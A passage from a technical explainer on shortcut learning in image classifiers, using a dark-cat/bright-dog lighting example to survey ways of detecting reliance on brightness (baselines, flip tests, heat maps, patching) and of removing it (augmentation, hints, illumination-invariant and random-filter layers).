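Lim and colleagues show that the search for large margins cannot be the whole explanation for reliance on the shortcut, because penalising large scores does not remove it. In a linear network with a squared-error loss, this penalty leaves the boundary between the classes where it was. With the logistic loss, a strong penalty moves the boundary towards the squared-error one, which still relies on the shortcut. They trace the remaining bias to variation within each group, and in their toy experiments group sizes stopped mattering when that variation was very small. The four-point example fits this, since each group is a single point and the final weights do not depend on the share of exceptions.

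### A failure without a correlation

Nagarajan and colleagues also made a network fail when the obvious spurious feature was independent of the label. They took 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs and tinted nearly all of them blue and about one in a thousand green, choosing at random regardless of species. When they tested the network on green photographs only, its accuracy dropped by 20% or more.

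Their explanation depends on how they made the tints. Each tinted photograph contained two copies of the same black-and-white picture, one in the blue channel and one in the green. In a blue photograph, the blue copy had 95% of the original strength and the green copy 5%, and in a green photograph these shares were reversed. Adding the two channels always gives back the original picture. Subtracting green from blue gives 90% of the original for a blue photograph, which is still a clear picture of a cat, but gives a negative for a green one. A network that relies partly on the difference does well as long as nearly all the photographs are blue. The damage shrank when one in ten was green.

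The argument is informal, but if it also applies to lighting, checking that cats and dogs are equally often in the dark would not be enough when there are hardly any dark photographs of either species. Darkening a photograph does not turn it into a negative, so the same mechanism may not apply. We would have to test whether a network fails on the few dark photographs.

### Classifiers that model the whole photograph

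All the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a photograph, p(y | x). Once any feature predicts the label well, further training changes them little. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of a photograph given that it shows a cat or a dog. It classifies a new photograph by using Bayes' rule to compare the probabilities for cat and dog. Such a model cannot fit the photographs well using brightness alone, because it also has to account for the ears, the fur and the sofa.

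Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five standard datasets. For the images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and picked the label that gave the best noise removal. They trained everything from scratch and chose settings without using knowledge of the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on the worst group or, for the tissue slides, on slides from a hospital absent from training.

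| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's gains are uneven. On CelebA, one of the discriminative alternatives did nearly as well, reaching 68.9%, and on CivilComments the generative classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues ruled out model size as the explanation for the gain on Waterbirds because larger discriminative networks did no better.

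Measurements on CivilComments are consistent with gradient starvation. In the discriminative model, the gradient from the majority examples soon vanished. In the generative model, it stayed about as large as the gradient from the minority examples and grew slightly.

To avoid shortcuts, a model has to choose the label by comparing p(x | cat) with p(x | dog). Generating images as a side task is not enough. Yang and colleagues showed that a network that both reconstructs the photograph and feeds an ordinary classifier still learns shortcuts. Li and colleagues found a similar result with text, where adding a generative objective to a discriminative model left its worst-group accuracy at about 35%.

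Generative classifiers do better only under certain conditions. In artificial data where the spurious feature was right 90% of the time, a generative classifier beat logistic regression on the minority group when the core feature varied little within each class. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. They conclude that generative classifiers favour the most consistently predictive features, which they assume will be the core ones. That assumption fails when lighting and class are completely correlated. If every cat is equally dark and their heads point in all directions, brightness is the more consistent feature. The researchers also say that diffusion classifiers currently require too much computation to use in practice.

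### Spanish code and English prose

Researchers recently put a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in the same position as the cat classifier, though it started with far more knowledge than a network trained on 2,000 photographs. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) to separate passages of computer code written in Spanish from ordinary English prose, using the neutral labels X and Y. When they then gave it the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

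They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text and found that the outcomes nearly fit a single ranking. A single strength score for each feature predicted which one training would pick in 92% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Features present throughout a passage, such as its language or odd spelling, were among the strongest. Brightness is similarly present throughout a photograph. Whether a passage was true was among the weakest features.

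Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, including in most cases where the model had favoured another feature. The prompt supplied a domain prior in words, which partly made up for what the examples could not show. However, the experiment was informal, AI tools did much of the work, and the experimenter thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

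## How can one tell that a classifier relies on lighting?

Training tends to favour features like brightness, but a particular network may not have learned to rely on them. The easiest test uses only the photographs, without the network. The most informative test requires two versions of the same photograph in different light.

### Predicting the label from brightness alone

One can train a small classifier on only the mean brightness of each photograph. In the cat collection it will score 100%, as the rule "dark means cat" does. This test takes minutes and proves that brightness predicts the label in the collection, but not that any network uses brightness.

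In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) ran a test of this kind on 54,305 photographs of single leaves, a dataset widely used to train plant disease detectors. The photographers had laid each leaf on a grey or black background outdoors, in sun or under cloud. Noyan kept only eight background pixels from each picture, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, and trained a standard classifier on them. It chose the correct class out of 38 for 49.0% of the pictures, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The same procedure scored 11.7% on handwritten digits, where the background carries no information and random guessing scores 10%.

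Noyan also tried classifying the pictures by a single number for how blurred each one was. This gave 11.7% accuracy, and 10.0% after removing the background. Cutting out the background therefore does not remove the traces of how someone took a photograph, and a cat photographed in a dark room still looks dark after it is cut out. The blur result is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, though, because the 2.6% chance rate assumes classes of equal size. In an uneven collection, always guessing the most common class would beat that rate.

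The size of the effect depends on how one builds the baseline. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) measured accuracy on patches that showed mostly background, using four network designs and five patch positions. On a 15-class version of the same leaf collection, average accuracy was 12.9%, against a chance level of 6.7%. On PlantDoc, another plant collection, the margin over chance was only 0.03 percentage points.

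Even if a baseline that uses only mean brightness performs at chance, the classes may differ in other lighting cues. The cats might sit under a lamp that casts hard shadows and the dogs under an even grey sky, with the same mean brightness. Or half the cats might be very dark and half very bright, with the dogs in between, and a single threshold would miss this nearly perfect cue. Adding a histogram of pixel brightness and the average of each colour channel to the baseline takes little effort.

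Datalab, a module of the open-source package cleanlab, can automate part of this. It gives each image a darkness score and then calculates how strongly that score is related to the label, as Aditya and Snorrason describe in *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*. It does the same for excessive brightness, blur, image size and a few other properties.

### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

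All these checks require someone to suspect lighting, or at least to list it as a possible shortcut. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) tried to find shortcuts without such a list. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, here 10 or 32, and rebuilds the image from them. Their version is trained to make each number record a separate property, such as brightness, colour or shape.

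Müller and colleagues ranked the numbers by how differently the classes were distributed along each one and by how much weight a simple classifier gave it. Then they varied one number at a time and rebuilt the picture, so a person could see what changed and judge whether it ought to matter. On six datasets, five of images and one of audio, the spurious feature was always among the top three numbers. In a collection of lemon photographs, the spurious feature was the zoom, because the bad lemons tended to appear in close-up. They believe nobody had noticed this before.

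None of the six shortcuts was lighting. The method also has difficulty when a shortcut is completely correlated with the class. If every cat photo is dark, one number may encode both darkness and cat-like shape. Müller and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays, where changing the number for the patient's position also changed how the lungs looked. They argue that a person can still spot the unwanted part. But this only shows that the correlation exists in the data, and the person still has to find out whether the classifier uses it.

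### Holding out a whole session

Holding out whole sessions avoids the weakness of a random split, but the student with one cat session and one dog session cannot do it, because removing the cat session leaves no cats to train on.

Suppose the student had instead visited five shelters for cats and five parks for dogs, and held out one of each. If accuracy falls from 99% on a random split to 70% on the held-out sessions, the network was using something that differs between sessions. That might be the light, the floor or the camera, and the camera-trap tests at new locations have the same ambiguity. If accuracy does not fall, the network may still be using brightness, because all five shelter visits could have taken place in the evening. It is therefore better to hold out sessions with unusual light for their class. The test is also less precise than it may seem, because 400 photographs from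 two sessions are only two samples of lighting.

A related test is to run the classifier on photographs from other sources. Noyan cites Mohanty and colleagues, whose leaf classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on images from elsewhere online. They thought that more images, and more varied ones, would fix this. Noyan suspects that the collection is biased, which more data might not fix. A later team extended the collection to 58 classes, but 31% of the classes had only field photographs and 48% had only laboratory ones, so a classifier could use the setting as a clue to the class.

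### Accuracy in each of the four groups

If some images of bright cats and dark dogs are available, one can measure accuracy separately in each of the four groups, as one does to compute worst-group accuracy. The four accuracies together are more informative than the lowest alone. In the invented figures below, one network uses darkness as evidence for "cat", while the other is less accurate on dark photographs of either animal.

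| Group | Uses darkness as evidence | Finds the dark hard |
|---|---|---|
| Dark cats | 98% | 75% |
| Bright dogs | 98% | 95% |
| Bright cats | 60% | 95% |
| Dark dogs | 60% | 75% |
| Aligned average minus conflicting average | 38 points | 0 points |

Both networks do badly on dark dogs, but only the shortcut makes the aligned groups better than the conflicting ones.

The groups have to be reasonably large. For accuracy p on n independent photographs, the usual 95% interval is

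p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 photographs in a group and accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 points, either way. A measured accuracy of 45% is therefore compatible with guessing. With 50 photographs, the interval widens to 14 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many photographs. The 38-point gap in the table, with 200 photographs per group, has an interval of about 5 points either way, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

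The lowest of four measured group accuracies tends to be below that group's true accuracy. If true accuracy were 90% in every group and each group had 200 images, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 88%.

Even a large gap doesn't prove that the network relies on lighting. If all the bright cats were photographed in one garden, the network may be reacting to the grass. A small gap applies only to the lighting in the test set, so a network that classifies lamplit dogs correctly may still fail on dogs photographed by moonlight.

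### Relighting the same photograph

One test is to darken the bright photographs that the network labels "dog" and count how many it then labels "cat". This changes the lighting but keeps the grass and the animal fixed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" in this way for any feature that can be added to an image. It calls a network spurious if more than 85% of the answers switch to the class that goes with the feature, and normal if fewer than 10% do.

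A high flip rate shows that the edit changed the classifier's answers, since nothing else differed. But the edit may have done this by hiding the animal, so the direction of the flips matters. A network that has learned to associate darkness with cats should relabel dogs as cats when the photographs are darkened, and rarely relabel cats as dogs. Flips in both directions suggest that the photographs have become too dark for the network to recognize the animal.

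A low flip rate is harder to interpret. In the two-weight classifier discussed earlier, the lighting weight settled at about 0.49. Suppose the shape weight is 3. A dark cat facing the camera scores 4.47, and brightening the photograph lowers the score to 1.53, which still means "cat". If the cat has turned its head away and its shape number is only 0.2, the same edit lowers the score from 2.07 to −0.87, and the answer flips. A test on clear portraits would therefore find no flips even if the network always uses lighting, so it helps to record the change in score as well.

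If the predicted class flips in none of 200 edited photographs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the test covers only that particular edit. If the software standardises the brightness of each photograph before the network receives it, darkening every pixel by the same factor may have no effect. A real night photograph also has grain and lost detail, and may have been taken in infrared light.

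In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut by relighting images. They gave 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles a standard distribution of lightness. For the confounded set, they then darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The table shows how often, in per cent, a network correctly ranks a random animal photograph against a random vehicle photograph. Guessing would score 50.

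| Training photographs | Confounded test | Balanced test | Standard-light test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Standard light | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The last column shows that a test set in which every animal stands in the same even light can miss the shortcut almost entirely. The confounded network lost over 30 points when lighting no longer matched class, but in standard light it scored less than 3 points below the network trained without a lighting cue. The confounded network had probably also learned shapes from the half of its training photographs that were not relit.

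### Why heat maps serve poorly here

A heat map, which colours each pixel by its supposed importance to the classifier's answer, can reveal a small, distinct cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on pictures of cats and cars, where every car picture had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner. On pictures with the square, one common kind of heat map peaked there 96% of the time and another 100%. The textbook adds that this helps only if one knows to check.

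Brightness has no corner to peak in. Take a classifier that uses nothing else:

score for "cat" = c − (k / N) × Σ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white, N is the number of pixels, and c and k are constants. A map of how the score responds to each pixel gives every pixel the same value, −k/N, and so comes out blank. Integrated gradients, a popular method, adds up the responses along a path that usually starts from a black image. Here it gives pixel i the value −k × xᵢ / N, which is a copy of the photograph apart from sign and scale. A pale dog on a dark lawn would stand out in the map, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier had found the dog, when it had only measured how much light the dog reflects.

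Clark and colleagues found much the same in trained networks. Four of the five methods they tried assigned more importance to the lightness channel when they brightened the test photograph and less when they darkened it, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave relit photographs a slightly higher value only in the network trained on images where lightness predicted the class, as a test for reliance on lighting should.

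Clark and colleagues also put a translucent watermark on cat and dog photographs. Its presence in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how much importance the heat maps gave that area. Whether it had been more common on one species during training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks. The horse classifier is therefore weaker evidence that heat maps work, since its map might have highlighted the copyright mark even if the classifier had not relied on it. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings, so better-tuned methods may do better.

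Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds, and linked one class in each to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used the flip test to confirm which networks relied on the cue, then compared each explanation map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Four mapping methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blur. Blur is the most similar of the three cues to lighting, though lighting isn't confined to the background as the blur was.

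The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it. A different method, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but not the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for the defective classifiers was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, the midpoint of the scale, among people who had not been warned about spurious cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and the concept method.

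*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Instead of inspecting single maps, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, compares how networks rank the blocks, and tests the results statistically over a whole dataset. That should help detect a tag in a fixed place, but a change of light over the whole picture may not show up in any particular block.

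### Following a cue through the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examined the network's internal computation to see how long a cue's influence stays where it entered. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a similar set of car pictures in which both the background and an accompanying object are spurious cues. For each picture, they made a second version with the same bird or car but with the cue removed or replaced. They kept only the pairs in which this change lowered the score for the original answer by more than a set amount.

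Next they ran both versions through the same network. At one layer at a time, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the cue-free run and put them into the original run. Their measure of the result is

W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − cue-free score).

A value near 1 means that the swap undid the cue's whole effect, and a value near 0 means that it undid almost none.

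W was high in early layers. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the network, it later fell and stayed low, typically from about 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread elsewhere, so replacing the values at its original location came too late to remove it. The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to removing the cue's values partway through the computation, not to removing the cue from the photograph, which would leave no influence to persist.

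Wang and Lu also trained an add-on that makes a similar replacement before that point, choosing the layer for each picture. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds, the distance from the cue-free prediction, as a share of the original distance, fell from 0.89 to 0.14. An untreated network should score 1 by that definition, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret.

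The method needs a mask that marks where the cue is. If the cue is the brightness of a whole photograph, the mask would cover the whole image. In a convolutional network, the swap would then replace every internal value with its counterpart from the relit photograph, so W would equal 1 at every layer, whatever the network had learned. For lighting, it is more informative to give the network each photograph as input and compare its outputs.

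## How can the knowledge that lighting does not matter be built into the images or the network?

Relighting a photograph is useful for training a network as well as for testing one. Let T be any change of lighting from an agreed range, such as dimming a picture to a tenth of its brightness. The knowledge that lighting does not change the species then becomes

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every photograph x and every T in the range.

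Earlier this equation defined invariance as a property of a network. Here someone who knows about animals imposes it as a requirement.

The requirement can distinguish the brightness rule from a perfect head-shape rule, which the labels in the cat collection cannot do. If we brighten one of the dark cat images, the head-shape rule still gives "cat", but the brightness rule changes to "dog" and so violates the requirement. This works without any photographs of cats in daylight because a person supplied the missing information by deciding that a brightened cat is still a cat.

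Augmentation uses the training set to teach the network that lighting does not matter. Adding a brightened copy of every cat and a darkened copy of every dog increases the collection to 4,000 photographs, with 1,000 in each of the four groups. The brightness rule's training accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, and the mutual information between brightness and label from 1 bit to zero. In the earlier two-weight classifier, the gradient contributions to the lighting weight now cancel, so that weight stays at zero and gradient descent increases only the shape weight.

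All of this depends on the choice of T, the edit that changes the lighting. If a brightened picture of a cat does not look like a picture taken in daylight, a network can classify every edited picture correctly and still fail on real ones. If the edit hides the cat's ears, it removes the core feature along with the spurious one. If the edit is too mild, it produces no bright pictures of cats.

### Hints, virtual examples and derivatives

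The idea of training on known properties of the answer is several decades old. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defines a hint as a property that we know the correct function has, even though we do not know the function itself. An invariance hint consists of pairs of inputs x and x′ that should get the same output. If g is the function that the network currently computes, its error on a pair is

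(g(x) − g(x′))².

Suppose g gives the probability that the animal is a cat, and the pair is a dark cat and its brightened copy. The brightness rule gives 1 for the original and 0 for the copy, so its hint error is 1, while the head-shape rule's is 0. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus some positive multiple of the hint error. Both rules have the same ordinary loss, so even a small multiple favours head shape. Computing the hint error requires no label, so photographs of unidentified animals can also be used.

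Abu-Mostafa requires the hint error to be zero for the correct function, so a true hint can never rule that function out. The method gives a hint more weight by training the network on more examples of it, rather than by multiplying its error. Abu-Mostafa's later review, *Hints*, calls these "virtual examples". Abu-Mostafa did not think this was always the best method, though. Building the invariance in directly, when possible, by normalising the input or designing the network accordingly, gives the full benefit of the hint.

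Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, tested a similar penalty on real changes in lighting. The penalty was the distance between the network's internal responses to two photographs of the same category. A robot arm photographed five objects under five controlled lighting conditions. The training set showed each object under only some of these conditions, and the test set contained the missing combinations. When the training set held three fifths of the combinations, the penalty raised accuracy on the missing ones by about 20%.

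Pairing photographs from the cat collection would not help, because all the cats in it were photographed in the dark and a network could give any two of them identical responses by measuring brightness. The two images in each pair have to differ in lighting, and when lighting correlates completely with class, someone has to make the second image artificially.

Augmentation teaches an invariance only on the training photographs and their altered copies, and the network may not be invariant on other images. *Generative Hints* (2026) therefore trains a generative model on the training set, draws unlabelled synthetic pictures from it and enforces the hint on those too. A generator trained on the cat collection would presumably produce more dark cats and bright dogs, so the hint could rule out the brightness rule only if those pictures were relit strongly enough.

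Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop* (1991), found a way to do without altered copies. They wanted a network to recognise handwritten digits despite small shifts and rotations. Let s(a, x) be the picture x after a transformation of size a, with s(0, x) = x. To find the direction in which the picture starts to change, they apply a tiny transformation, subtract the original and divide by a. This gives the tangent vector. They then add a penalty for any change in the network's output G along that direction:

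penalty = μ × (rate of change of G(s(a, x)) with a, at a = 0)²,

where μ sets the penalty's weight.

For a uniform change of brightness, s(a, x) = (1 + a) × x, and the tangent vector is the photograph itself. If a classifier's score is c − k × (mean brightness), its rate of change with respect to a is −k × (mean brightness), so the penalty pushes k towards zero. The penalty squares this rate, so brighter photographs contribute more to it. If the cat photographs average 20 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the dog photographs 130, a dog photograph contributes 6.5² ≈ 42 times as much as a cat photograph.

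A more serious difficulty is that the penalty only constrains how the network behaves very close to each training photograph. A network could switch abruptly from "cat" to "dog" at a brightness of 75. Its output would be flat around 20 and 130, where the training photographs lie, so the derivative would be close to zero at every photograph and the penalty would have almost no effect, even though the network uses only brightness.

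In one experiment, Simard and colleagues taught a network this kind of local flatness. The target function had three plateaus, and they gave the network one training point on each, with a derivative of zero. Training settled after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 when they instead used several nearby points per plateau. Local flatness suits small shifts of a digit, but it isn't enough for a sixfold change of light.

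Leen (1994) showed that, for infinitesimal distortions, training on distorted copies is equivalent to adding a derivative penalty weighted by the variance of the distortions. The equivalence is no longer exact for larger distortions. This is an advantage here, because training on a copy that is 6.5 times brighter constrains the network's output at that brightness, while a derivative penalty constrains only its response to small changes in lighting.

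### How much to brighten and darken

Standard brightness augmentation may not remove the shortcut either. If the cat photographs again have an average brightness of 20 and the dog photographs 130, multiplying the brightness of each photograph by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, a common setting, spreads the cats from 10 to 30 and the dogs from 65 to 195. No photograph falls between 30 and 65, so although the shortcut is slightly harder to find, a network that puts its threshold at 50 still classifies every augmented photograph correctly.

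The classes overlap only if the largest factor is more than 130/20 = 6.5 times the smallest. The range from 0.5 to 1.5 is too narrow, since its ratio is only 3. Even when the classes overlap, brightness remains a cue. With factors from 0.25 to 4, the cats range from 5 to 80 and the dogs from 32.5 upwards, so anything darker than 32.5 is certainly a cat and anything brighter than 80 a dog.

A better procedure is to randomize the final brightness instead of the factor. Each photograph is assigned a random target between 20 and 130, regardless of species, and multiplied by whatever factor reaches it. A cat with a target of 130 gets a factor of 6.5, and a dog with a target of 20 gets a factor of about 0.15. Average brightness then carries no information about the species. This is targeted augmentation, which varies the one feature that should not matter over its whole range and leaves the others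 unchanged. Someone must first identify the feature and measure it in each class, which takes a few minutes for brightness.

Multiplying pixel values to brighten a dark photograph can erase detail. A pixel of 60 on a cat's pale ear, multiplied by 6.5, would become 390, but the scale stops at 255, so the ear turns into a white patch. Correcting brightness also leaves other differences in place, such as the grain of a night photograph.

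Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, report what looks like a real case of the failed augmentation. They trained on bright dogs and dark cats from the public pictures described earlier, then tested on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network scored 40.3%. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 raised this to only 43.5%. They do not give the average brightness of the two classes, so it is not certain that the narrow range caused the failure.

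### Illumination and reflectance

Instead of showing the network many lightings, one can compute something that lighting does not affect. The simplest physical model of a photograph treats each pixel as a product:

pixel value = illumination × reflectance,

where reflectance is the fraction of light that the surface sends back. Reflectance belongs to the animal and illumination belongs to the occasion.

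Suppose that two neighbouring points on a cat's face have values of 40 and 80 in daylight. In a tenth of the light they become 4 and 8. Both values have changed by a factor of ten, but the second is still twice the first, because the illumination cancels in the ratio. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, which is convenient for a network since its layers add and subtract:

log 80 − log 40 = log 8 − log 4.

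Rounding limits this, because ordinary image files store whole numbers. In a tenth of the light, values of 40 and 44 become 4 and 4.4, and the file records both as 4, so a faint edge in the fur disappears. In a hundredth of the light, even the stronger edge is recorded as 0 and 1 instead of 0.4 and 0.8, and no formula can recover the original ratio.

The cancellation also assumes that the two points receive the same light. If the edge of a shadow falls between them, the ratio depends on the lighting as well as on the cat.

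Ratios recover only relative reflectance. A pixel of 20 could be black fur that reflects a tenth of a light of strength 200, or paler fur that reflects half of a light of strength 40. If fur fills the frame, there may be nothing in the picture to distinguish the two. A white wall behind the cat that reflects 90% of the light would have a value of 180 in the first case and 36 in the second, but this distinguishes them only if we know that the wall is white.

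No function can be invariant to all lighting and still tell objects apart. *In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves this by showing that, for any two images, one can construct a single matte object that produces both under two simple lightings. Suppose a function f gives the same output for an object under every lighting. Then f(A) = f(B) for any picture A of a cat and any picture B of a dog, because a single object could have produced both. The same holds for every other pair of images, so f must give the same output for all images.

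This result does not rule out the whole project, because the proof allows objects with whatever shape and surface pattern would produce the two pictures. Nobody needs to classify an animal whose face looks like a cat's when lit from the left and a dog's when lit from the right. Chen and colleagues responded by turning to probabilities. The other solution is to restrict T. If relighting can only multiply the whole picture by a constant, ratios of neighbouring pixels are exactly invariant and still distinguish a cat from a dog. The agreed range in the invariance equation is therefore a necessary part of the prior, and a useful layer has to make some such assumption about how light varies.

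### A colour-invariant first layer

In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues built such assumptions into a layer that sits in front of an ordinary image network. They started from a model of how materials reflect light and tried five edge detectors, four of them designed to ignore some aspect of the lighting. The most successful, called W, ignores intensity. It works as follows:

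1. At each pixel, the layer combines the red, green and blue values into three numbers. One is the overall intensity E, the second is roughly red minus blue, and the third is roughly red and blue together minus green.
2. It measures how quickly each of the three changes from left to right and from top to bottom, after some smoothing. This gives six rates of change.
3. It divides each rate by E. Between the points with values of 40 and 80, the change is 40 and the average intensity is 60, which gives 0.67. In a tenth of the light the figures are 4 and 6, which again gives 0.67.
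4. It squares the six results, adds them up and takes the logarithm. Then it shifts and rescales the whole map so that its values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The output is a single map of edges, which replaces the colour photograph as the network's input. One part of the layer, the amount of smoothing, is learned during training, because heavier smoothing removes more noise but also more fine detail. The amount learned from daytime pictures also worked best on night pictures.

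To test the layer, Lengyel and colleagues collected pictures of ten kinds of common object. They trained on 1,000 daytime pictures per class and tested on 300 daytime and 300 nighttime pictures per class. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs. Photometric augmentation here means random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation.

| Network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no photometric augmentation | 79.0% | 36.0% |
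| Ordinary, with augmentation | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| W layer, no photometric augmentation | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| W layer, with augmentation | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The layer alone improved nighttime accuracy more than augmentation alone, and using both improved it most. Daytime accuracy did not fall. Still, the best network was nearly 22 points less accurate at night than by day, so the physics accounts for only part of what changes at night.

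Step 3, the division, seems to matter most. An edge detector without it, in the same kind of layer, reached only about 50% at night, and simply normalising the colour photograph reached about 42%. Step 4 alone cancels uniform dimming, because multiplying every pixel by a constant adds a constant to the logarithm, which the shift to an average of zero removes. The division must therefore be correcting for light that varies within the picture, as it does around a street lamp.

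More invariance did not mean more accuracy. The three other detectors also ignore shadows and shading, and one ignores the colour of the light as well. They scored between 50% and 54% at night. They miss edges between colours of low saturation and seem to amplify noise in dark areas, so they could lose the outline of a grey cat's head against a grey sofa.

The layer also helped a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. When the network was trained only on daytime streets, the layer raised its score for overlap with the correct regions from 34.1 to 41.6 on one set of night pictures and from 30.6 to 34.5 on another. The best methods that had also trained on night pictures reached 49.4 and 42.5, so the prior made up for only part of the missing night data.

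None of these experiments had a correlation between class and lighting, because all ten classes were in daylight during training. They show that the layer helps a network cope with unfamiliar light. In the cat collection, the layer would instead need to remove lighting information that the network would otherwise use to tell the classes apart. If the dark photographs were uniformly dimmed versions of daylight ones, a cat would have nearly the same edge map in both, and brightness would be removed before training began. Real night photographs differ from daylight ones in more than overall brightness. The reflection model assumes matte surfaces and a single, even light source, and processing by cameras and software makes pictures fit the model even less well.

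The layer also discards colour. When Lengyel and colleagues gave the network the original colour image alongside the edge map, it did worse. In the cat example, adding the original image would also have restored the brightness information.

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, do combine the two, in a later method for finding objects in dark pictures. They take the logarithm of each colour channel and pass it through small filters whose weights must add up to zero. If neighbouring pixels receive the same illumination L and have reflectances R₁, R₂ and so on, the output of a filter with weights w₁, w₂ and so on is

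Σ wᵢ × log(L × Rᵢ) = log L × Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢ × log Rᵢ.

The first term on the right vanishes because the weights add up to zero, leaving only reflectance. A filter with weights 1 and −1 gives the difference between two neighbours, as in the example of 40 and 80. Training can produce any other weights that satisfy the constraint, so the filters can detect more complex patterns than edges. Subtracting one colour channel from another also removes the effect of the angle between the surface and the light.

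They tested the filters on a set of images of objects in poor light and another of faces in the dark. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well one of their detectors found and labelled its targets.

| Version | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| Fixed differences between neighbours | 73.8 | 64.5 |
| Learned filters, no constraint | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Learned filters, weights adding up to zero | 75.2 | 67.4 |

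The constraint that encodes the physics accounts for only half a point in each column. Most of the gain came from letting the network learn its filters on logarithms of pixels. Hong and colleagues also tried leaving the filters out and instead penalising the detector when its features changed with illumination. That version scored 71.6 on the objects, slightly below the ordinary detector, which fits Abu-Mostafa's advice to build an invariance in directly where possible.

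The method protects less against a lighting shortcut than the term "illumination-invariant features" suggests, because the detector receives the filter outputs merged with the original picture and can still use its brightness. This did no harm in these tests because the researchers both fine-tuned and tested the detector on dark pictures. But a network trained this way on dark pictures of cats and bright pictures of dogs could still use brightness to tell them apart.

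### Random filters

Lee and colleagues put a filter with random weights in front of the network, instead of one designed to remove brightness, and drew new weights at every training step. The network receives the same cat picture in false colours, then as something like a negative, then with its edges exaggerated. Only features that survive all these changes reliably indicate the label, and the outline of the head survives most of them. A small share of the pictures skip the filter because training only on scrambled pictures is difficult.

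They developed the method for agents that learn to play video games. In one game, agents trained against a single background reached the goal in 34.6% of attempts when the background was new. Adding the random layer and a penalty for responding differently to clean and filtered pictures raised this to 78.1%. The experiment with cat and dog pictures was a side experiment, but it is the closest test of the example here.

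| Training method | Bright dogs, dark cats (training) | Dark dogs, bright cats (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 40.3% |
| Random patches covered | 95.9% | 41.2% |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation varied | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| Half the pictures inverted | 91.0% | 47.1% |
| Random layer | 95.9% | 84.4% |

Turning the pictures grey also helped, though less than the random layer. The ordinary network did worse than guessing on the reversed test, but it must have learned something about shape, because a rule based only on brightness would score 0%.

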